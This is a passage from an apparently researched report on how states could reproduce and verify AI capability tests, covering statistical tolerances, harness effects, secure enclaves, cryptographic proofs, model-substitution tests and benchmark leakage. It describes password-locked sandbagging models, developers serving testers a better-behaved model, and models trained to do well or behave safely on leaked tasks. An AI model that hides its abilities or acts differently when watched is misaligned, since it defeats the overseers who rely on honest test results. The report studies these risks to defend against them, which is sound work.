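The gap is now 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the two runs had disagreed on 40 tasks, 14 one way and 26 the other, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the gap would be 1.9 standard errors. Both cases produce the same two overall scores, so a state that publishes only its total withholds the task-by-task results that others need to judge a disagreement.

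The task-by-task results also show where a gap comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing such systems, gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks after a single run, but by 0.300 on one of those tasks. A state that found such a pattern should look at that task's log before drawing conclusions about the model.

Repeating the runs helps further. If qᵢ is the chance that the model solves task i, and w is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) over all tasks, the standard deviation of the score between runs is:

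SD = √(w / n)

Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks, which corresponds to a w of about 0.11. With the same w, a 200-task test would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between runs, and the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. If each state ran every task ten times, the standard error of the gap between their average scores would fall to about 1.1 points.

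How many tasks would it take to detect a gap of 3 points, say between 30 and 33 per cent? A common standard is to use a test that would mistake chance for a real gap only 5 per cent of the time and would detect a real 3-point gap 80 per cent of the time. The number of tasks is then:

n = 7.85 × V / (k × 0.03²)

Here k is the number of runs per task, and V is the variance of the difference between the two states' results on a single task. V is 0.43 if each state draws its own tasks from a large pool, and about 0.225 (twice w) if both use the same tasks.

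| Comparison | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| Different tasks, one run each | About 3,760 |
| Same tasks, one run each | About 1,960 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | About 390 |
| Same tasks, ten runs each | About 200 |

Few agent tests have thousands of tasks, so repeating a smaller set is the practical choice. In July 2025, the institutes made ten attempts at each of 119 hacking tasks. If those tasks were as unstable as the software ones, that would have been enough to detect a gap of about 4 points.

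Repeating the test can't measure how well the model would do on other tasks, though. For a 200-task test with a score near 33 per cent, the choice of tasks alone leaves an uncertainty of about 2.3 points, however often a state repeats them. This uncertainty matters if a state wants to claim that the model has a certain level of general hacking skill, but not if the question is whether two states get the same result on the same test.

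### The same model at 70 and 100 per cent

All these effects are small compared with the one seen on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score measures how efficiently the agent plays by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people take.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

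OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI wanted a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting history. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores for three newer models.

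| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

(The last adapter score comes from ARC Prize's results list, which appears to show adapter scores for these models.)

The choice of harness changes which model comes first, so two governments could honestly publish opposite rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points on the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 points with the adapter.

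The effect of a single setting can also depend on the harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent at low effort. With the adapter, all six effort levels scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. A state that chose low effort on the Standard harness to save money would have spent more, because that run cost $38,166 and the maximum-effort run cost $26,098.

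It is easy to mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent, although the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's own software. A government that compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 per cent could badly misjudge the speed of progress. The Standard scores, 7.8 per cent for Sol and 62.7 per cent for Astra, still show a very large improvement.

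The adapter relies on features that any customer can switch on. A tester can go further and build knowledge of the task into the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The tester's skill contributed to the first score but didn't carry over to the second game.

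ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July result by saying that its official scores left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. A common setup is sensible for comparing models but less suitable for testing dangerous abilities, because a criminal who wants to break into a power company can build whatever harness works. An agreement on such abilities would need one score from a common harness, which states can compare, and another from the best setup anyone has found.

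### What should count as a reproduced result?

Just as a data centre with very large error ellipses can agree with almost anyone, an AI tester could run too few tasks and declare every gap insignificant. The opposite mistake is possible with a very large test, where even a trivial gap is statistically significant. An agreement therefore needs a tolerance in points as well as a limit on uncertainty. For a test with about 200 tasks, it could use this rule:

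1. Both states use the same version of the model, tasks, harness, settings and grader. Each runs every task ten times, and reports every run.
2. They calculate the gap d between their average scores and its standard error s, using the task-by-task results.
3. The result counts as reproduced if the whole range from d − 2s to d + 2s lies between −5 and +5 points.
4. If it doesn't, both states double the number of runs. If the range still doesn't fit, the result counts as not reproduced, and they compare logs to find out why.

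With ten runs, s would be about 1.1 points. Under a 5-point tolerance, two states would pass if their averages were within about 2.9 points of each other, and honest repeats would pass about 99 per cent of the time. Under a 3-point tolerance, the averages would have to be within about 0.9 points, and four in ten honest repeats would fail the first round.

The requirement to report every run is meant to stop states from choosing the one they like. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, the best of ten is on average about 3.7 points above the mean, and the worst is as far below it. If one state published its best run and the other its worst, their scores would differ by more than 7 points on average, from variation between runs alone.

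The table applies steps 3 and 4 to results from this section and the previous one. The school mathematics scores come from single runs, so I used the margins of error for a test of that length.

| Results | Gap in points | Range in points | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 36%, one run each on the same 200 tasks | 6.0 | −0.7 to 12.7 | More runs needed |
| The same averages after 20 runs each | 6.0 | 4.5 to 7.5 | Not reproduced |
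| School mathematics, Singapore's first score and the US score | 6.5 | 4.6 to 8.4 | Not reproduced |
| School mathematics, UK and US scores | 1.6 | 0.0 to 3.2 | Reproduced |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash before and after its update | 5.2 | Unknown, but extends above 5 | Not reproduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on two harnesses | 29.7 | Not needed | Different tests under step 1 |

Software faults made Singapore's first mathematics score wrong. The institutes found the faults by reading the logs together, so following the rule would have led them to look in the right place. The UK and US scores pass easily, even though their zeta score was at the limit that radionuclide laboratories accept.

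The DeepSeek case is narrow, and a smaller update could go undetected. Each state could check for unannounced changes by running 50 of the tasks ten times each at the start of its test and again at the end. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a 5-point change would look suspicious but a 2-point change would not. This check would also miss a change made between the two states' tests, so the second state should start by repeating some of the first state's tasks.

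A fixed tolerance of 5 percentage points is too loose when rates are near zero. If one state finds that a model helps with 1 per cent of dangerous requests and another finds 4 per cent, the results differ by only 3 points, but the second rate is four times the first. For rare behaviour, an agreement would have to set a much smaller tolerance and require many more attempts.

It would also have to define success over several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting, besides the average, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts and the share it solves every time. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and almost no chance of solving it all ten times. For hacking, the share solved at least once may be more relevant, since an attacker can often try again.

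Scores near a legal threshold need a separate rule. Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 35 per cent or more. After ten runs each, one state gets 34 per cent and the other gets 36. They have reproduced each other's result, but they disagree about whether the safeguards apply. They should combine their runs and count the model as below the threshold only if the combined score plus two standard errors is below 35. Here the combined score is 35 per cent with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the safeguards would apply. Scores of 32 and 34 per cent would combine to 33, and the safeguards would not apply.

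If doubtful cases count as over the line, a developer will sometimes have to add safeguards to a model that is really just below it. Counting them as safe would be worse, because a developer could then benefit from a short, noisy test. The stricter rule gives it a reason to pay for more runs.

Such a calculation wouldn't help with a threshold of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores far below it on one harness and far above it on the other. For a dangerous ability, the higher score should count, provided other states can reproduce it with the same setup and the tester hasn't put the answers into the harness. This is because a valid high score shows that the model can do the task, while a low one may only mean that the tester set the model up badly.

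## How could a state check a test of a model it may not hold?

Unlike a recording from Makanchi, the weights of a leading closed model aren't safe to copy to every state, because anyone who has them can run the model, remove its safeguards or build a competing product. Developers and their governments are unlikely to share them. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received such weights unencrypted so that a test could stay secret.

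A state can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers with its own tasks, if the state has enough chips. For a closed model, it has to settle for one of several substitutes, listed below from weakest to strongest.

### Re-scoring a signed log

The weakest substitute is for a state to regrade the outputs in a log signed by the tester. Three institutes checked Singapore's grades this way in July 2025, though without the signature. If the state's grades agree with the original ones, the published score follows from the logged outputs.

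The state still has to trust that the model produced those outputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest developer can make them up. The signature on an invented log is as valid as the signature on a real one.

Recomputing some of the outputs would expose this, but rounding errors make the comparison harder to interpret. A small mismatch might mean fraud, or only that the chip added some numbers in a different order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to remove most of this ambiguity. With the same type of chip, software, weights, number format and division of work between chips, Cankaya got results that matched to the last bit, even on A100 chips from two different cloud companies. Nearly all the conditions needed for a match stay fixed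 during a test, except the batch size, which the tester has to log as one extra whole number for each step of the calculation. Exact matching failed only for some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. A verifier may therefore not need the same type of chip as the tester, although the program has reproduced a full calculation only for Qwen 3 4B, a very small model.

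Whoever recomputes the log needs the weights, which rules out a foreign government. A body that both sides trust could do it, and it would only need to recompute a sample. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that the tester first commit to its records, for instance by publishing a hash of each one, and that the verifier then choose at random which to check. If the tester has faked a share f of the entries and the verifier recomputes m of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is:

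P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

A tester would have to fake about 60 of the 1,190 attempts, or 5 per cent, to shift a score from the hacking tests of July 2025 by five points. Recomputing 59 attempts picked at random would catch at least one of the fakes 95 per cent of the time.

Random checks don't help if the tester deletes its worst runs before committing to the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. A run started from outside would leave a trace in that record even if the tester deleted its log. So far the device is only a schematic design.

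### Testing through the developer's interface

A state can run the test itself if the developer gives it an account with a limit on requests or tokens. The state uses its own copy of the harness to send the questions to the model over the internet. It grades the replies and keeps the log, so it doesn't have to rely on somebody else's. It then knows that the developer's computers returned those replies and that nobody left out the bad runs.

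This is the normal way to test a closed model, and anyone who can pay for ordinary access can do it. But an ordinary account may have filters that block dangerous requests, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says that developers sometimes give more privileged access to trusted organisations such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. This can include a version of the model without the filters or a view of the model's reasoning, but the extent of access varies.

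The developer sees every question, which is a serious drawback if the tests are secret. The state also can't see which model answered. The developer could recognise the state's account and pass its requests to a weaker or better-behaved model.

### Meeting at a neutral site

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect and jointly control. The developer brings the weights and the state brings its tasks, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code before it runs and can refuse a test that would reveal its secrets. Only the agreed result leaves the building. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers in an emergency, for example if the host country tried to seize them.

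A program can't settle some questions, such as whether an answer about a chemical weapon would really help an attacker. Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine the material inside the site and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. They suggest signalling it with a flag that observers could watch from far outside. A state could learn from one answer whether a score is above an agreed limit. From seven, it could work out the score to the nearest percentage point, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions. They would also have to restrict the assessors, because they would remember what they had seen. A fairly mild restriction would be to ban them from working for any government or major AI company for several years.

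A run at such a site would show that the file the developer brought, tested in the agreed way, got the reported result. The state would still have to trust that the developer had brought the right file and that nobody had tampered with the chips before delivery. The site also couldn't safely test an agent that uses the live internet, because the connection could carry secrets out. One of the hacking puzzles from July 2025 needed a file from the internet, so the organisers would have to bring a copy to the site.

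No site of this kind seems to exist. The nearest precedents are the controlled rooms where Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code. Harack and colleagues think states could have the necessary hardware and buildings within a few years with a serious effort, but building such a site is a much larger commitment than opening an account.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

Secure hardware can do much of the same work without anyone having to travel. An enclave is a closed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a report of the software it is running, a process known as attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask and colleagues describe similar procedures for testing a model this way:

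1. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The state and the developer each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. They also compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. Ideally, anyone can build that software from public source code and get the same hashes.
3. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the state sends its encrypted tasks and grader. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
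4. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the tasks, then runs the test.
5. It publishes a signed statement that ties those hashes to the score.

The statement shows that the model matching one hash got the stated score on the tasks matching another hash, and neither side has to reveal its files.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three sets of 500 prompts. Their enclave had no graphics chip, which made it slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. (They say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the enclave's is about 48.) The enclave was also short of memory, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent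 on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. The enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the original, but the score it produces is still for the compressed model.

Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and most of the slowdown from using enclaves has gone. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells such services, describe a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips. The secure mode added 6.7 per cent to the running time. A model of that size has to be spread over several chips, and according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the secure mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also encrypts data passing between them.

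In the most important demonstration, outside organisations tested a closed model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, used questions from a safety benchmark that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The enclave hid the model's weights from the testers and their questions from Google. Two years earlier, the pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* had run GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology data set.

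The Gemini test still required a lot of trust. In principle, a developer may hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't check. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. A company and a friendly auditor can reasonably accept such compromises, but a rival government probably wouldn't. It would also have to trust the American companies that made the chips (Intel and Nvidia) and ran the data centre (Google).

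Physical access is a bigger problem. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. They could also obtain attestation keys that undermine Nvidia's system. With those keys, the owner of a computer could produce a convincing report for a test that never ran in an enclave. Harack and colleagues assume that a capable state with unrestricted access to the hardware may be able to defeat any such protection. The enclave for a test between rivals would therefore have to be at a neutral site, or at least under joint guard.

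An attestation report can be accurate even if the software it describes is faulty. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm found in the enclave system WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI. Attestation would have correctly identified the software even with these problems in it.

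Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of enclave. This makes a false result less likely but theft of the model's weights more likely. To illustrate how safeguards combine, Harack and colleagues imagine one safeguard that an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of defeating and another with a 5 per cent chance. If these were two independent makes of enclave, the attacker would have only a 1 per cent chance of forging the result on both (0.2 × 0.05). But breaking either one would be enough to steal the weights, and the chance of that is 24 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.95). A developer would probably prefer to use only the better enclave.

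Experts disagree about how soon governments could rely on this hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested AI services within two to three years, although Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the hardware still needs research before it is good enough for regulation or treaty verification. The more cautious view seems right for a treaty, because the attacker could be the government that hosts the machines.

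### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. In the system that South and colleagues built, the developer first converts the model into a form that suits such proofs and commits to a hash of the weights. It then runs the test as usual and computes, for each answer, a proof that the weights with that hash produce that answer to the question. It publishes the proofs together with the score, and any state can check them on its own computer. The state has to trust the mathematics and the program that does the checking, but not a chip manufacturer, a cloud company or a host country.

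The difficulty is the amount of computation. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a GPT-2-type language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for a later system, zkLLM, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. One proof took 388 seconds to compute and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, a test with 200 questions, each run ten times, would take nine days to prove and 79 minutes to check.

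Those figures assume one proof per answer. South and colleagues' system needs a separate proof for every token, so at zkLLM's speed, proving the answers would take about 12 years on one machine if each were 500 tokens long. Many machines could share the work, but GLM-5.1 is also about a hundred times larger than Llama-2-7B. The result of an agent test also depends on what happened in the sandbox, not only on the model's arithmetic.

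The new method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes only milliseconds. Its proofs contain the values along a path through the network, apparently instead of the whole calculation, so a single proof is probably weaker evidence. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights. A developer might accept revealing those weights for a few spot checks, but thousands of proofs could reveal more and more of the model.

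### Is the tested model the one people use?

A developer could pass a test with one model and offer the public another, or change the public model later. If the public service runs in enclaves, a hash of the model's weights can reveal the switch. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave that serves the public compares the hash of its weights with the one in the test statement, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed record that links it to the model, the prompt and the test score. South and colleagues would instead let a user or an auditor challenge the developer to prove that a past reply of their choice came from the tested weights. The developer can compute the proof afterwards, so the service doesn't slow down. Random challenges would make regular substitution risky.

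If a provider rounds a model's weights slightly to save memory, the hash of the weights changes completely, even if the replies hardly change. But the hash stays the same if the developer changes the instructions, filters or reasoning settings around the model. Such changes can greatly affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on one harness and 100 per cent on another. The developer should therefore commit to the whole setup as well as the weights.

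Without attestation or proofs, a state can only compare replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. It then measures similarity as the share of positions at which two replies have the same token, and calculates:

D = S(copy, copy) + S(interface, interface) − 2 × S(copy, interface)

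S is the average similarity between replies to the same prompt. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy agree at 30 per cent of positions on average, and so do two replies from the interface. If the copy and the interface both run the same model, a reply from the copy should also agree with one from the interface at about 30 per cent of positions, and D should be close to zero. If the copy's replies agree with the interface's at only 25 per cent of positions, D is 0.10.

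To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester records a difference. This threshold produces a false alarm for about 5 per cent of honest interfaces.

With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical change, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, 77 per cent of the time. It was much weaker when the only change was that the provider stored the weights with 16 bits instead of 32. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Only one or two of those should be false alarms. Some of the 11 differed more from the original than a completely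 different model would have.

Later methods deal with particular versions of the problem. *KBF* (2026) is meant for customers who buy access through a reseller. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for the many legitimate ways in which providers run the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for changes in one interface over time.

| Test | False alarms | Changes caught | Needs for comparison |
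| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 5%, by design | 77% of the time for a typical change | A trusted copy, or earlier replies from the same interface |
| *KBF* | None in 16 honest cases | All 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money | The developer's official interface |
| Mei and colleagues | Within the chosen limit for all 26 honest interfaces | A 10% substitution, with a few hundred requests | Apparently a local copy of the model |
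| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Not directly comparable | Similar to methods that need more access, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box test | Earlier replies from the same interface |

Sixteen honest cases are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if *KBF* wrongly flagged 17 per cent of honest resellers, it would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of those 16. A state that repeats Gao and colleagues' test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. It could require two positive results in a row, with fresh prompts, before it accuses anyone. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to one in 400, but it would also cut the chance of catching a typical change from 77 to 60 per cent.

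For a closed model, the harder problem is finding a trustworthy reference to compare with. *KBF* relies on the developer's official interface, which a suspicious government would doubt. One solution is to collect a reference sample during an enclave test or at a neutral site. The model would answer a few hundred extra prompts, and the state would later send the same prompts to the public interface. A state could also compare the replies its official account receives with those received by accounts it has opened under other names. If they differ, the developer may be treating the tester specially.

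A developer that sets out to deceive is harder to catch than a careless reseller. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research finding that software-only methods do not reliably detect subtle substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to expose a reseller whose "GPT-5" answered differently from the official one, but it warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

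### A valid signature on a faulty sensor

An attested model test has the same weakness as signed data from Makanchi, which could be authentic and still come from a faulty seismometer. The hash identifies the file that ran, but it can't show that the model's answers reflected its real abilities.

Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could defeat these checks by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The file would have the right hash, the enclave would accurately report a low score, and a cryptographic proof of that score would be valid. The public interface would pass every comparison because it would serve the same model.

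AI testers have no equivalent of the CTBTO's reference sensors, because nobody knows in advance what a new model should be able to do. They have to look for hidden abilities in other ways, such as examining the model's internal activity while it works. Pour Demain used a tool from UK AISI to show that this can be done inside an enclave, so an auditor wouldn't need to take the weights away. In that test, the secure mode added about a third to the running time, mostly because the tool makes the processor send instructions to the graphics chip one at a time over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid some of this delay.

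Another way is to give the model some further training inside the enclave and see whether its scores jump, since further training can unlock abilities that a password protects. But researchers are working on models that resist further training, to stop criminals from removing their safeguards. Harack and colleagues point out that this resistance would also block the check.

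## What would it cost to give every state the tests?

A government that studies NDC-in-a-Box may learn how small an explosion has to be to go undetected, but it can't change how the explosion shakes the ground. If an AI developer gets hold of a test's questions, it can train its model on them and change the result.

A company selling a model wants it to score well on mathematics, but might prefer a low score under an agreement on dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends hiding test questions from developers because a developer could train a model to do badly, or to behave safely, on those particular tasks. The measurements below all concern inflated scores, so they don't show how far a developer could push a score down.

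### How much do leaked questions change a score?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, the school mathematics test that three institutes ran in 2024. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and less than 1 per cent of GSM8K.

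When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. This probably overstates the effect of the leaks they found, since the model could have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. But the method also misses questions that a model has learned but doesn't recite.

Controlled experiments give a cleaner measure of how much training on a test raises scores. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies made little difference, but about 100 raised scores to near the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

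Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used larger models and invented 2,048 tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on a secret, so a model without it scored about 25 per cent, no better than chance. Singh trained one copy of each model on the secrets for half the tasks and another copy on the secrets for the other half. Training on the secrets raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced this gain, and restructuring them still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

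The two experiments gave different results for rewording, probably because Schaeffer's tiny models had memorised strings of text, while Singh's had learned which answer belonged to which task. Singh's reworded tasks also kept the code that linked each one to its answer. A tester therefore can't assume that rephrasing a leaked question makes it safe to reuse.

Agents show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results on 89 software tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but another result is difficult to explain without a leak. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi included all four ranges that the hidden grader checked.

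Tests can leak into training data without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company dropped that set of software problems. The problems came from public code, which many AI developers use for training, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some of them.

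### Tests that are dangerous to read

A test of biological or hacking ability may also help a reader who wants to cause harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for agents, recommends tasks that match the steps of a path to serious harm, so that the scores show whether a model could complete the whole path. A full set of such tasks would give a reader an outline of that path. The run logs may be more dangerous than the tasks, because the log of a successful run contains the answers.

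Evaluators mostly respond by keeping the material to themselves. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most leading developers now run private biosecurity tests, and that there is little guidance on arrangements between fully public and fully private. *BioDisclose* (2026) offers one such arrangement. Researchers who want its most dangerous prompts must state their purpose, institution and plan for handling the data. They may receive only the part they need, and they may not pass it on.

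These rules resemble the CTBTO's contracts for outside researchers, but breaking them would do far more harm. Nobody can take back leaked weapons questions, and a treaty body has little power to punish a government that passes them to its own weapons laboratory.

An organisation can restrict access to data even among its own staff. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, lets its researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see, and it restricts most services to approved devices (METR, 2026). A treaty with 100 testing centres would need similar controls at every centre.

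A state could also run a dangerous test without seeing the questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes SecureDNA, a system that compares customers' DNA orders with a list of hazardous sequences without revealing either to the other side. An enclave could similarly run the questions on a model without revealing the questions to the state or the model to whoever wrote them, but the state couldn't judge whether the questions were any good.

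### Five ways to share less

Testers can protect the questions in several ways, and each one limits the checks that other states can do.

| Remedy | Rerun | Re-scoring the logs | A state's own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public harness, secret questions | Only where the questions are kept | Only by people cleared to read them | Yes |
| Release after use | Yes, if the model still exists | Yes | Yes |
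| Hash published before the test | Only once the questions are released | Only once the logs are released | Yes |
| Different secret set for each state | Each state, on its own set | Each state, on its own set | Yes |
| Fresh questions to a shared specification | No | No, unless states swap logs | Yes |

**A public harness with secret questions** lets any state look for faults in the software. Schaeffer and colleagues found one in a widely used open harness, which gave the test's own reference solutions a score of only about 70 per cent. But outsiders can't check the secret questions, which may also have faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench problems that a model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59 per cent of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites research showing that flaws in tasks or scoring can make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100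 per cent in relative terms.

A random sample would give outsiders some idea of the questions' quality. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method in which the owner commits to the whole set of questions. An unpredictable number, issued every three seconds by a public beacon, then determines which questions the owner must reveal. If 16 per cent of the questions were flawed, a sample of 30 would have a less than 1 per cent chance of containing no flawed ones. The tester would then have to retire the 30 revealed questions.

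Secrecy also depends on how the tester reaches the model. METR runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that agree to keep no data. An ordinary test of a closed model shows every question to the developer, which is why Trask and colleagues ran theirs in an enclave. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out hardly changed the estimated length of task that most models can complete, but reduced it by 40 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). A leak could explain that drop, but the model might also just be good at the kind of research task in the public part.

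**Releasing questions after use** eventually allows every check, but the tester then needs new questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) considers it ideal to test all models at once on unseen questions and then discard the questions. It concedes that this is extremely demanding for the people who write them, and that models from different rounds become harder to compare. It suggests replacing a fixed share each round. If a tester replaced 200 of 1,000 questions, the other 800 would still connect the new scores to the old ones. A developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time a state can repeat the test, in which case the state could only re-score the logs. Some dangerous questions can never be released.

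**A hash published before the test** commits the tester to its questions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs: it reveals nothing about the contents, and nobody can later open it to show something different. The tester should add a long random string to each question before hashing it, or outsiders could guess a short question and check the guess against the hash. It should also commit to the answers and grading rules. The commitment stops a tester from dropping awkward questions after seeing the results, but not from showing them to a favoured developer beforehand.

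*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes such a scheme and gives a reason to keep grading blind. In its pilot study, judge models changed some of their scores when the test was no longer blind.

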